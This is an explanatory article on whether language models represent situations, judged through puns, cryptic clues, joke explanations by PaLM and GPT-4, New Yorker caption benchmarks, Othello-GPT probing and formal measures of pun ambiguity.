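# Puns, cryptic clues and indirect reference as tests of whether language models model situations

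## Wordplay, indirect reference and the question of situation models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers disagree about how much these programs understand of the sentences they handle, and some test this with wordplay and indirect speech, including puns, jokes, riddles, cryptic crossword clues, hints and roundabout descriptions. These are useful tests because the words leave out much of what matters. Someone who gets a joke has normally worked out a small scene and noticed something odd in it. A language model that gets the joke may have worked out the scene too, or its training text may have included so many jokes that it can produce the right answer without doing so.

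A pun uses one word to suggest two meanings. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", "sail" is the pun word and "sale", which it calls to mind, is the alternative word. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) calls a pun heterographic when it plays on two words that sound alike but are spelled differently. A homographic pun plays on two senses of a single spelling, as in the paper's example of a ball that seems to grow until "it hit me".

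Cryptic crossword clues require more steps. In "Stories from broken slate (5)", "stories" defines the answer and "broken" indicates an anagram of "slate", giving TALES. Read as ordinary English, the clue seems to be about a cracked writing tablet. Solvers call this the surface reading and learn to distrust it.

The other two kinds of item come from everyday talk. If you ask a friend whether she liked the play and she answers "The costumes were nice", you gather that she did not. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. When a waiter says that the ham sandwich wants his bill, he means the customer who ordered it. This is indirect reference, which picks out a person or thing without naming it. The waiter's version is metonymy, or naming one thing to refer to another connected with it. Pronouns, descriptions and allusions also refer indirectly.

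### Situation models and world models

Psychologists of reading have a precise version of the idea of "working out the scene". According to Zwaan and Radvansky's *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998), many and perhaps most cognitive psychologists thought until the early 1980s that readers build and store a representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed their minds. In one, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch proposed that readers also build a situation model, defined in a passage quoted by Gernsbacher as the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons" and the general situation a text is about. In the other, Philip Johnson-Laird called much the same thing a mental model. Both books still allowed for memory of the text. Graesser and Zwaan distinguish three levels: the exact wording, which readers mostly keep only for the latest clause;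 a stripped-down record of what the text explicitly states; and the situation model, which also includes people, settings and events that the text only suggests.

An experiment from 1972 shows the difference between the levels. John Bransford and two colleagues had people listen to sentences and later asked whether they recognised similar ones. People who heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and a fish swam beneath *them* often thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*. People who heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake, although the wording differed by the same single pronoun. The listeners had remembered the layout, which is the same for both sentences if the turtles are on the log, because a fish under them is also under the log. If the turtles are beside the log, changing the pronoun puts the fish in a different place.

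A situation model represents one particular state of affairs, including who is involved, what happens, where and why. A world model is more general. It represents how things are and how they behave, and readers draw on it to build situation models. Psychologists make a related distinction between a schema and a situation model. In Zwaan and Radvansky's example, a schema represents how a restaurant visit usually goes, while a situation model represents a certain lunch with K. at Chez Pierre. General knowledge helps readers with particular cases. In a study Zwaan and Radvansky describe, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%.

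*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) applies the distinction to machines. Its example is a Winograd schema, a type of pronoun puzzle, in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam. The reader's world model includes the fact that styrofoam gives way easily. The reader needs that fact to work out that this particular table is made of styrofoam, which is part of the situation model.

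Usage in AI is looser. In work on robots and game-playing programs, a world model is a component that predicts how an environment will change given what an agent does, as defined in the survey *World Models* (2026). Other researchers use the phrase for any internal representation of a situation. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), for example, puts its section on tracking a described situation under the heading "World models 2". A claim that a language model "has a world model" can therefore mean that it has general knowledge, can simulate the results of actions, or keeps track of what is happening in a story. The tests with puns and clues mostly bear on the last.

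### Two ways to get one pun

To understand the boat pun fully, a reader has to represent a person who acquired a boat and a seller who had offered it. The reader needs to see that "because" introduces a reason, and that the reason could be either that the boat was on the market or that it was meant for sailing. Both reasons have to fit the same purchase. The reader must also know that "sail" and "sale" sound the same, that "for sale" is a fixed phrase in English and "for sail" is not, and that the writer chose the odd spelling on purpose.

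A model could classify the sentence as a pun, and even name the correct alternative word, from word associations and the sentence's form alone, without representing a buyer, a seller or a boat. "Boat" and "sail" often appear near each other, while after "it was for", "sale" is common and "sail" is unusual. "Sale" and "sail" also appear together in lists of words that sound alike and in many collections of puns. Finally, a short first-person sentence with "because" in the middle resembles a joke.

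The pun detector in *The Boating Store Had Its Best Sail Ever* (2020) relies on cues of this sort. It combines numerical representations of words in their context with representations of how the words sound, and it detected and located puns better than earlier methods. The contextual representations could contain some information about the scene, so the result does not prove that a system can detect puns without representing the scene.

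Zangari and Marcuzzo trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to classify sentences from a standard pun collection as puns or non-puns. On held-out sentences from that collection, it reached an F1 score of 92.5. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of puns a system finds with the share of its "pun" answers that are right. On two newer sets, in which each pun has a non-pun made from it, RoBERTa scored 64.0 and 65.7, slightly less than a program would score by always answering "pun". The researchers had kept the pun words of the training sentences out of the test sentences, so RoBERTa could not have relied on remembered word pairs. It had probably learned the style of the collection instead. When the researchers mapped RoBERTa's representations of the sentences, many already clustered by template before the pun training, such as jokes of the form "Old so-and-sos never die".

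That leaves two hypotheses about any correct answer. Under situation modelling, the model has built an internal representation of the state of affairs, and its answer depends on that representation. Under surface association, the answer comes from learned links between words, formats and typical answers, and nothing in the model represents the situation. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions in four places.

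A model that represents situations should do about as well on new items as on old ones, provided the subject matter is ordinary, whereas a model that relies on associations should do worse the further an item lies from its training text. But a new sentence may reuse familiar wordplay. A new joke about a yacht dealer can rely on "sail" and "sale", so getting it is little evidence that a model represents the situation.

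Altered items separate the hypotheses better. These are familiar puns or riddles with a small change that removes the trick but keeps the format. "I bought a boat because it was for fishing" still has the boat, the "because" and the rhythm, but no second meaning. A model that follows the situation should answer that this is not a pun, while one that follows the format should still answer "pun".

A model's explanations of puns are hard to interpret. A model that represents the purchase should be able to explain how each meaning fits it, and to adjust the explanation when the details change. A model relying on association should produce a stock sentence about "a play on sail and sale", and for a non-pun it may suggest an alternative word that nothing in the sentence supports. But many web pages explain jokes, so a good explanation of a well-known pun could itself be a learned association.

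The last place to look for evidence is inside the model. Language models are neural networks, which process text as long lists of numbers called activations. If a model represents the situation a text describes, some pattern in the activations should correspond to that situation, and changing the pattern should change the answer. Performance alone cannot settle whether it does, because a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

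They offer a test instead. Let W be the world and α the process that turns a state of the world into input, say a person seeing a boat sale and writing a sentence about it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple read-out g from those activations gives the same result as a simple description φ of the world itself:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

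For the boat sentence, φ might record only who bought, what they bought and whether it was on offer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add the important condition that an equally simple read-out must fail on the raw input, since otherwise the network learned nothing that the data did not already hold. Counts alone of which words occur near each other contain rough information about gender and about which capitals belong to which countries. Surface association can therefore capture some facts about the world, so finding such facts inside a network does not by itself rule out surface association.

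The two hypotheses are the ends of a scale. The extreme case of association is the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that answers every question from an enormous stored table. Few researchers think language models are quite like that. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that the same model can reproduce memorized fragments, apply shallow rules of thumb and form more abstract internal representations. The paper suggests asking which mechanisms carry out a given task instead of where language models as a class belong on the scale. A model could answer "sail" and "sale" from association, and an unfamiliar pun from something closer to a scene. It could also represent only part of a scene, such as the boat and the buyer without the offer. Human readers also keep some memory of the wording alongside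 the situation model.

### Where the dispute began

Much of the present argument goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020). They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They formalize meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

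Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and one day cuts the line and starts replying to A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can send back praise, because B used to praise similar-sounding messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller point out that A had been supplying much of the meaning of the octopus's replies herself. Listeners fill in what speakers leave out, as when they take "two China trips" at a party to be two people just back from China.

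The story is out of date as a forecast of what programs could produce. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice. But they have also learned from more than bare text, including people's judgments of their answers, and Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained purely on form. Their claim is also one of principle, so good scores do not bear on it directly. They considered the possibility that programs trained only on separate texts in two languages might one day translate as well as conventional systems. They wrote that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who holds their view could say the same about a perfect score on puns.

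The most influential experimental answer used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games made of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

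The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing particular games could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations encoded the state of the board. They trained probes, small separate programs, to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same kind on an untrained copy of the network were wrong on about 26%, so the information came from training. To test whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed,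 then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on that new board. On average there were 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which cannot have appeared in training.

The first probes had to be nonlinear, meaning that they combined the activations in fairly complicated ways. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises work from 2023 onwards in which simple linear probes sufficed. It also describes how the network updates its representation of the board, then uses that representation to find legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board.

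So learning to predict sequences can produce an internal state that stands for a situation and drives the output. This is what situation modelling requires, and it refutes the idea that next-word training can only yield surface statistics. How much it implies about English is less clear. An Othello record fixes the position completely, and millions of games all follow the same few rules, whereas a sentence about a boat gives clues to a scene and leaves most of it open. The Othello result also doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who asked for a link to things outside language. That link is still debated. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, recounts Mandelkern and Linzen's reply that the words in training text come with a history of people using them for real things, and that a speaker today can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Wordplay tests address the narrower question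 of whether a system tracks the situation described. A system could keep perfect track of buyer, boat and price whether or not its word "boat" refers to boats.

### Four things that shift a score

Even that narrower question is hard to answer from a test score, because scores can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to understanding. The best known is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Pun tests are especially prone to it because people often copy good puns and most pun research has used a single public collection from 2017. To avoid the problem, Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 128 puns, some from websites, some from memory and some they wrote themselves. With the same prompt, which contained a definition and six examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.8 on the old collection and 81.0 on the new one. Contamination may explain part of that 11.8-point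 gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the new set also has harder non-puns, each of them a rewritten pun, and its puns from websites may well be in the training data too.

Tokenization can make a model fail at wordplay even when it represents the situation. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how the model then represents each token as a point in a space of many dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts end up near each other. If "slate" is a single token, the input does not show that it has the same letters as "tales". Nor does the input show that "sail" rhymes with "pale". A model can learn such facts only indirectly, from text that mentions or reveals them. It might therefore represent a boat sale in full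 and still miss the pun, or find the definition in a cryptic clue and fail at the anagram. Such failures are evidence of gaps in its knowledge of letters and sounds, but they do not test its situation model.

Response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the item, can also distort scores. In Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?*, Jose Camacho-Collados, a co-author of the university's pun research, says that models label sentences of the type "Old X never die, they just X" as funny whatever X is. The effect on the score depends on the test's mix of puns and non-puns. If half the items are puns, a program that answers "pun" every time finds every pun and is right half the time, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Zangari and Marcuzzo's new set is also half puns, and when they simply asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a yes or no, it scored 73.3, only 6.6 points higher. On a test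 made up entirely of non-puns, always answering "pun" would push the score towards zero.

Finally, many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zangari and Marcuzzo imitated it by telling five models to think first. On the old collection, with the six-example prompt, this raised Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 74.6 to 82.4 and lowered Gemini from 89.3 to 82.7, without any retraining. Newer models learn to reason during training, so their gains may be larger and steadier, but they are just as hard to interpret. Written steps let a model spell out a word letter by letter, which gets around tokenization. They also let it write down who is selling what to whom, and it is debatable whether the model already had that situation model or built it only while writing.

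## Explaining jokes: PaLM and the New Yorker cartoons

Asking a model to explain a joke should reveal more than asking whether a sentence is a pun, because a good explanation includes facts that the joke leaves out. In 2022 and 2023 such explanations became some of the best-known evidence that language models understand what they read, in large part because of one figure in one paper.

### Google's examples

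In April 2022 Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google published a paper on PaLM (Pathways Language Model). PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, which was more than three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. One figure showed PaLM's explanations of several jokes. Each prompt gave two other jokes with explanations, followed by the new joke. The researchers wrote the test jokes themselves, so PaLM could not have memorized them. They conceded in the caption that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. The Next Web reproduced the caption in *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022).

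In one of the jokes, the speaker was going to fly home to see family on April 6th. The speaker's mother said, "Oh great, your step dad's poetry reading is that night!", so the speaker is now flying in on April 7th. PaLM explained that the mother is trying to get the speaker to go to the reading, but the speaker doesn't want to go, so the speaker is moving the flight to the day after.

The joke doesn't mention what the speaker wants. To infer it, a reader has to see that a guest who arrives on the 6th would be expected at the reading, that "Oh great" expresses the mother's pleasure and not the speaker's, and that the new date is just late enough to miss the event. PaLM's explanation gets the people, the dates and the motive right. It probably overstates the mother's part, since she may only be pleased at the coincidence. It also doesn't explain the humour, which comes from the speaker dodging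 the reading without admitting it.

That is a good answer, but it is hard to know what to conclude from it. The figure gives no failure rate, so a reader can't tell whether PaLM usually did this well or whether the researchers picked its best answers. It also gives no scoring rule, so an explanation that gets the facts right but misses why the joke is funny could count as a pass or a fail.

The figure also lacks a control, such as an ordinary message with the same structure as the joke. Suppose the speaker had moved the flight to April 5th to be sure of a seat at the poetry reading. A model that follows the situation should describe an eager stepchild, while one that has learned that people avoid poetry readings, and that the prompt calls for a joke, might still say the speaker is avoiding the event. The closest thing to a control among PaLM's published answers is an item about the difference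 between a zebra and an umbrella, in which the punchline simply defines both. PaLM called this an anti-joke and said the listener was expecting a funny answer, whereas GPT-3 answered that the two words sound similar. PaLM did much better, but anti-jokes of this form are themselves a familiar type, and a single item can't show how often PaLM would get such cases right.

### Hinton's criterion

The most prominent person to take these explanations as proof of understanding was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), a television interview from May of that year, he said that he had been using jokes as "a kind of litmus test" of whether these systems really understood what was going on, and that he was slightly shocked that PaLM could explain why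 a joke was funny. He still held to the test in a June 2026 podcast interview. In an extract in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says that to understand why a joke is funny "you have to understand quite a lot".

Accounts differ on how much the jokes contributed to Hinton's alarm. On television he gave them as one of three reasons. Another was that ChatGPT knew thousands of times more than any person, although it had only about a trillion connections and the brain has roughly 100 trillion, which suggested to him that it had a better way of storing information. The third was that many copies of a model can learn from different data and then share the results by copying their connection strengths, whereas people have to use sentences. But when Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked what had changed his mind, Hinton mentioned only PaLM and the joke, then said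 that this might be a better form of intelligence and that, if so, it would replace us. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* credits the joke in its headline, but in the article his line about being "history" follows a passage on how networks share information.

Hinton's point about explaining jokes is about whether a system understands, while his points about storage and sharing are about whether it learns better than a brain does. He would still have those other two reasons for worry if the joke test proved nothing.

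He granted that language models are in a sense autocomplete, but said that really good autocomplete requires understanding what someone is saying. Google's jokes make a strong case for this. They were new, so PaLM could not have been repeating an explanation from a web page, and its answers contain things that the jokes leave out. In one joke, the speaker explains why the speaker and a girlfriend are such a good match. The speaker gets excited at the smell of food and alert when the doorbell rings, and the girlfriend is ecstatic to see someone she saw five hours ago. The joke never mentions dogs, yet PaLM's explanation opens by saying that it is about dogs. In another, the speaker should have started writing a paper at 5:00, plays with a language model for ten minutes, and then finds that it is 9:30. PaLM put the time actually spent at 4.5 hours, a figure that appears nowhere in the joke.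 It is natural to think that only a system that has worked out what is going on could fill gaps like these.

Even if PaLM didn't copy its explanation, that doesn't show it worked out the scene. Excitement about food, alertness at the doorbell and joy at a reunion after a few hours are all very common in writing about dogs, so learned links between words could produce "dogs" without any representation of the couple. Explaining why the couple match does depend on who has which habit. The speaker has two and the girlfriend has the other, so both of them behave like dogs. PaLM's explanation included the girlfriend's habit but didn't attribute any to the speaker. GPT-3's explanation missed the dogs altogether and described two people who are different but compatible. The lost evening is better evidence, because arriving at 4.5 hours requires taking 5:00 as the start and 9:30 as the end, and treating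 the ten minutes that the speaker mentions twice as a mistaken impression.

It also isn't clear that by "understanding" Hinton means having what psychologists call a situation model. His example in the television interview was a choice between a world where all cats are female and all dogs male, and a world where it is the other way round. Both are biological nonsense, but most people find the first more natural. Hinton explains that, after a lot of learning, the brain's pattern of activity for "cat" is more like its pattern for "woman" than for "man", and he thinks language models work the same way. That may well be right, but it describes general associations between concepts, not any particular cat or woman. By this standard a model could understand the dog joke without representing who in the couple does what.

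Jokes seem like a good test partly because the test works on people. If a friend explains a joke, we conclude that she got it, and we are usually right, because she is unlikely to have read thousands of explanations of similar jokes, whereas a language model may have. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a related point about Hinton's more recent claim that chatbots are already conscious. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* quotes Chiang as arguing that no detail of an observation makes it convincing by itself, because its context matters too.

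### Three tasks from a caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption. Readers send in captions, the editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for a winner. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from the 704 usable cartoons in 14 years of these contests, which they present in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep*. They describe Google's work on jokes as a qualitative exploration, and their benchmark supplies most of what that work lacked.

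The New Yorker jokes are harder than Google's because the reader often has to work out how the caption relates to the picture. One cartoon shows people with enormous mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A reader has to notice the size of the mugs and then think of how much milk would go into one.

The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Matching.** The model gets a cartoon and five captions. All five were finalists, but four of them come from other contests. Guessing scores 20%.
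- **Ranking.** The model gets two captions for the same cartoon, a finalist and one that did not reach the final, and has to say which people rated more highly. Guessing scores 50%.
- **Explanation.** The model writes a few sentences on why a caption is funny. One of the researchers had written 651 such explanations, averaging 60 words, for comparison.

Models took the tests in one of two settings. In the first they received the image itself. In the second they received descriptions by crowd workers, who noted where the scene takes place, what it literally shows and what is unusual about it, and added links to relevant Wikipedia pages. The descriptions allowed Hessel and colleagues to test text-only models, and to separate errors in reading the image from errors in understanding the joke. But they also give away much of the joke, for example by stating that the mugs are absurdly large.

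The table gives the main scores, in percent. CLIP is an OpenAI model that links images with text, and T5-11B is a Google text model. Hessel and colleagues trained CLIP, T5-11B and GPT-3 on part of the benchmark before testing them. They gave the May 2023 version of GPT-4 only five worked examples in its prompt.

| | Matching | Ranking: crowd's favourites | Ranking: editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
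| T5-11B, caption only | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| CLIP, from the image | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3, from descriptions | 75.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, from descriptions | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People, from the image | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The human scores are rough because they come from three people, two of whom wrote the paper, who each tried 100 items per task. Still, the gap on the matching task is large. People beat the best model given the image by about 30 points, and they beat GPT-4 by almost ten points even when it was given the descriptions.

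Matching requires the cartoon, because T5-11B scored no better than chance when given only the captions. But it may not always require a model of the scene. Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that linking depicted objects to words in the caption is sometimes enough. For example, a caption about a window probably goes with the cartoon that has a window in it.

A recent experiment suggests that practice at word association can improve a model's performance on the New Yorker tests. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a single-word clue that connects several words on a board. The game contains no scenes or jokes. After training, the models' scores on New Yorker matching rose from 40.6 to 43.3, from 53.6 to 53.9 and from 57.1 to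 59.6, and an AI judge rated their explanations of the captions slightly higher. The gains are small and may not be real, and Deshpande and colleagues did not run the comparison that would separate the effect of word association from that of their training method in general. The models are also much smaller than the best systems of 2026.

### Comparing explanations

For the explanation task, Hessel and colleagues showed crowd workers two unlabelled explanations of the same caption and asked which was better. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Workers preferred explanations written by people to GPT-4's in 67.7% of comparisons. In an earlier round, they preferred people's explanations to those from a version of GPT-3 trained on the task 87.8% of the time. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of comparisons.

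The two-thirds figure measures how often workers preferred the human explanation, not how often GPT-4 misunderstood the cartoon. Hessel and colleagues examined the 39 cases out of 130 in which all three workers preferred the human explanation, and found that GPT-4 had usually misread the picture. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture. In another case, it wrote that the barber, rather than the customer, had been launched into the air. As a rough guess, GPT-4 plainly misread the scene in somewhat under 30% of cases, though there may be more errors among the pairs on which the workers split.

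These errors are informative because GPT-4 had all the elements of the joke (the hole, the cave, the speakers and the caption) but misunderstood how they fit together. In GPT-4's reading, the speakers are insulting their own home, as anyone who keeps track of where they are standing will see. Missing this is a failure of situation modelling, which knowing more words or jokes would not fix.

The workers agreed with each other much less when comparing human explanations with GPT-4's than when comparing GPT-4's with GPT-3's, with agreement scores of 20.9 and 86.4, where 100 is perfect. In the eight cases where all three preferred GPT-4's version, the human explanation was slightly inaccurate three times, and in the other five both explanations expressed the same idea in different styles. The human explanations had an advantage, because the researcher who wrote them left out any cartoon they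 didn't understand.

Hessel and colleagues also scored the explanations automatically, by counting the word sequences each one shared with the human version. GPT-3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4, 5.07 against 4.99, although workers preferred GPT-4's explanations almost every time. GPT-3 had learned how such explanations sound, but this surface similarity did not indicate whether its explanations were good.

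### Jokes that depend on the news

Cartoon captions and puns are both narrow kinds of humour. *Who's Laughing Now* (2025), a survey of research on computational humour, points out that an explanation test needs no list of humour types in advance, so researchers can use the same test on very different jokes. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, used such a test on 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types. Half were puns from the public 2017 collection, either homographic (one spelling) or heterographic (two words that sound alike). The other half were highly rated jokes from Reddit. Some of these take only common sense to understand, and the rest, which Loakman and colleagues call topical, also take knowledge of real people or events. For example, to understand a joke that new Teslas come with "an Elon Musk" instead of a new-car smell, a reader has to know who runs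 the company.

Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 explained every joke, producing 4,800 explanations. One of the researchers, a linguist by training, rated each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether what it said was right) and for completeness (whether it covered everything that mattered). An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. PaLM's explanation of the dog joke would probably score well on accuracy but lose points on completeness. In Loakman and colleagues' results, too, models left things out more often than they got things wrong.

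No model explained all four types of joke reliably, and the types differed in the expected order. Loakman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Its coefficients imply that the odds of a good explanation were about 1.8 times as high for homographic puns as for heterographic puns. Compared with heterographic puns, the odds were 0.60 times as high for Reddit jokes that need only common sense and 0.56 times as high for topical jokes.

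The models explained topical jokes, which need knowledge of real people and events, less well than puns. But ordinary Reddit jokes were almost as hard to explain, so the need for outside knowledge adds little difficulty on average. Puns may be easier partly because their explanations nearly always have the same parts, a word and its two meanings, whereas an explanation of a joke about a father who fails to come back like a boomerang could go wrong in many ways. Contamination may also play a part, since the 2017 puns appear throughout the research literature. The models had probably seen most of the Reddit jokes too, which date from 2008 to 2019, but Loakman and colleagues checked a sample and rarely found explanations online.

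Two students re-rated 320 of the explanations and agreed with the main rater 80.5% of the time on whether an explanation was good. A difference as small as the one between the two kinds of Reddit joke could easily disappear with another rater.

Model size mattered far more than joke type. The odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger model of each pair, and Loakman and colleagues saw the biggest difference on topical jokes. Their example is a joke about the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat capsules of laundry detergent. The joke claims that the detergent's maker has earned enough from the teenage snack market to advertise at the Super Bowl. The large versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all picked up the reference, but none of the small versions did.

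The small models failed in two different ways, however. Llama and Gemini attributed the humour to "absurdity", a stock phrase that would fit almost any joke. GPT-4o Mini suggested that sales of detergent went up because teenagers are messy eaters. This is wrong, but it coherently connects the teenagers, the snacks, the detergent and the money. It looks like a situation model that lacks one crucial fact about the world. A rubric that marks both kinds of answer down for missing the challenge would hide this difference.

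Loakman and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, smaller systems derived from DeepSeek's R1. The smaller one performed worst in the study, and the larger one did not beat the other large models. The researchers suspect that its training had concentrated on mathematics and code, and that long chains of steps gave the small model more chances to reach a wrong reading.

### Picking the funniest caption

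The ranking task in the New Yorker benchmark is a weaker test of understanding than the matching task, although it seems to require more, since the model has to tell a good joke from a less good one. The three people in the human baseline matched captions to cartoons 94% of the time, so they evidently got the jokes, but they agreed with the magazine's editors about which caption was better only 64.6% of the time. T5-11B, which had never received the cartoons, scored 64.5% on ranking, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 did a little better than the people.

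A model can predict the editors' choices fairly well without any representation of the scene, by learning how finalists tend to be written. Earlier studies of the contest, summarised by Hessel and colleagues, found that a caption's readability and the predictability of its wording helped to identify the funnier one. People who understand both captions may still disagree with the editors because their tastes differ. Both captions for the giant mugs, "Can you please pass the cow?" and "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous", suit the picture, so preferring the second doesn't show that someone missed the joke.

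The crowd's favourites are a better measure. Contests with crowd ratings average about 445,000 ratings each, which smooths out individual taste. Here people scored 83.7% and the caption-only model scored 59.4%, so some of what makes a caption popular does depend on the cartoon. GPT-4 scored 73.3%, about halfway between the two, but it's unclear from the score how much of its remaining gap with people comes from failing to get the joke and how much from failing to guess what other people like.

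*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tests from Google DeepMind, has newer results from a harder version of the task. Models read a description of the cartoon and choose the funniest caption, with a 10% chance of guessing right. GPT-4o scored 23%, DeepSeek's R1 20% and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, 16%. With 200 questions, the order of the three may be partly luck, but none of them did well. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and later generations may do better.

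On another task in the same collection, long arithmetic with newly invented operations, GPT-4o scored 5.5% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 73%. Kazemi and colleagues found that reasoning models gained least, and sometimes lost ground, on humour, sarcasm, common sense and causation. They take this as a sign of limited progress in "softer" reasoning skills, and they list the caption task under humour understanding. The caption results have a simpler explanation. The funniest caption is whichever one a large number of strangers happened to prefer, so a model could follow every joke in the list and still be unable to work out the winner step by step, as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. To test whether it had followed the jokes, a researcher would have to ask it to explain the captions, including those it rejected, and score the explanations separately from the choice.

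## Altered puns

Google's joke figure had no controls. Pun researchers have since built some by altering puns so that the wordplay no longer works. What makes a pun work determines what a model has to detect in an altered one.

### Two measures of a pun

A pun needs more than a word with two meanings, since most common English words have several and most sentences are not puns. In *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013) proposed two measures of what else a pun needs, ambiguity and distinctiveness, and developed them further in a 2016 paper. Ambiguity is high when a sentence leaves the reader undecided between two meanings. Distinctiveness is high when different words in the sentence point to each meaning. In the boat pun, "bought" points to "sale" and "boat" points to "sail".

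The model behind the measures has a reader work out which meaning a sentence is about, m₁ or m₂, and also which of its words are there because of that meaning and which are filler. For a sentence with words w,

ambiguity = −P(m₁|w) log₂ P(m₁|w) − P(m₂|w) log₂ P(m₂|w)

where P(m₁|w) is the probability of the first meaning given the words. Ambiguity is 0 bits when only one meaning is possible and 1 bit when both are equally likely. The other measure is

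distinctiveness = D(F₁‖F₂) + D(F₂‖F₁)

F₁ assigns a probability to each way of dividing the sentence into supporting words and filler, assuming the sentence is about m₁. F₂ does the same for m₂. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the same words support both meanings equally, distinctiveness is 0.

Suppose that "bought" is 9 times as likely in a sentence about a sale as in English generally, but only as likely as usual in a sentence about sailing, and that the reverse is true of "boat". In a simple version of the model, every word has an even chance beforehand of being filler, so a word that is r times as likely given some meaning multiplies that meaning's score by 1 + r. "Sale" scores (1 + 9) × (1 + 1) = 20 and "sail" scores (1 + 1) × (1 + 9) = 20. If the two meanings were equally likely beforehand, each now has a probability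 of one half, and the ambiguity is 1 bit.

The probability that a word supports a given meaning is r/(1 + r). If the sentence is about a sale, that probability is 0.9 for "bought" and 0.5 for "boat". If it is about sailing, the two figures swap. Distinctiveness comes to about 2.5 bits. In "I bought a house because it was for sale", if "house" is 3 times as likely as usual given a sale and no likelier than usual given sailing, the scores are 40 for the sale and 4 for sailing, and ambiguity falls to 0.44 bits. "Is that a sail?", heard without context, again has 1 bit of ambiguity, but no word favours either meaning, so distinctiveness is 0 and the sentence isn't a joke.

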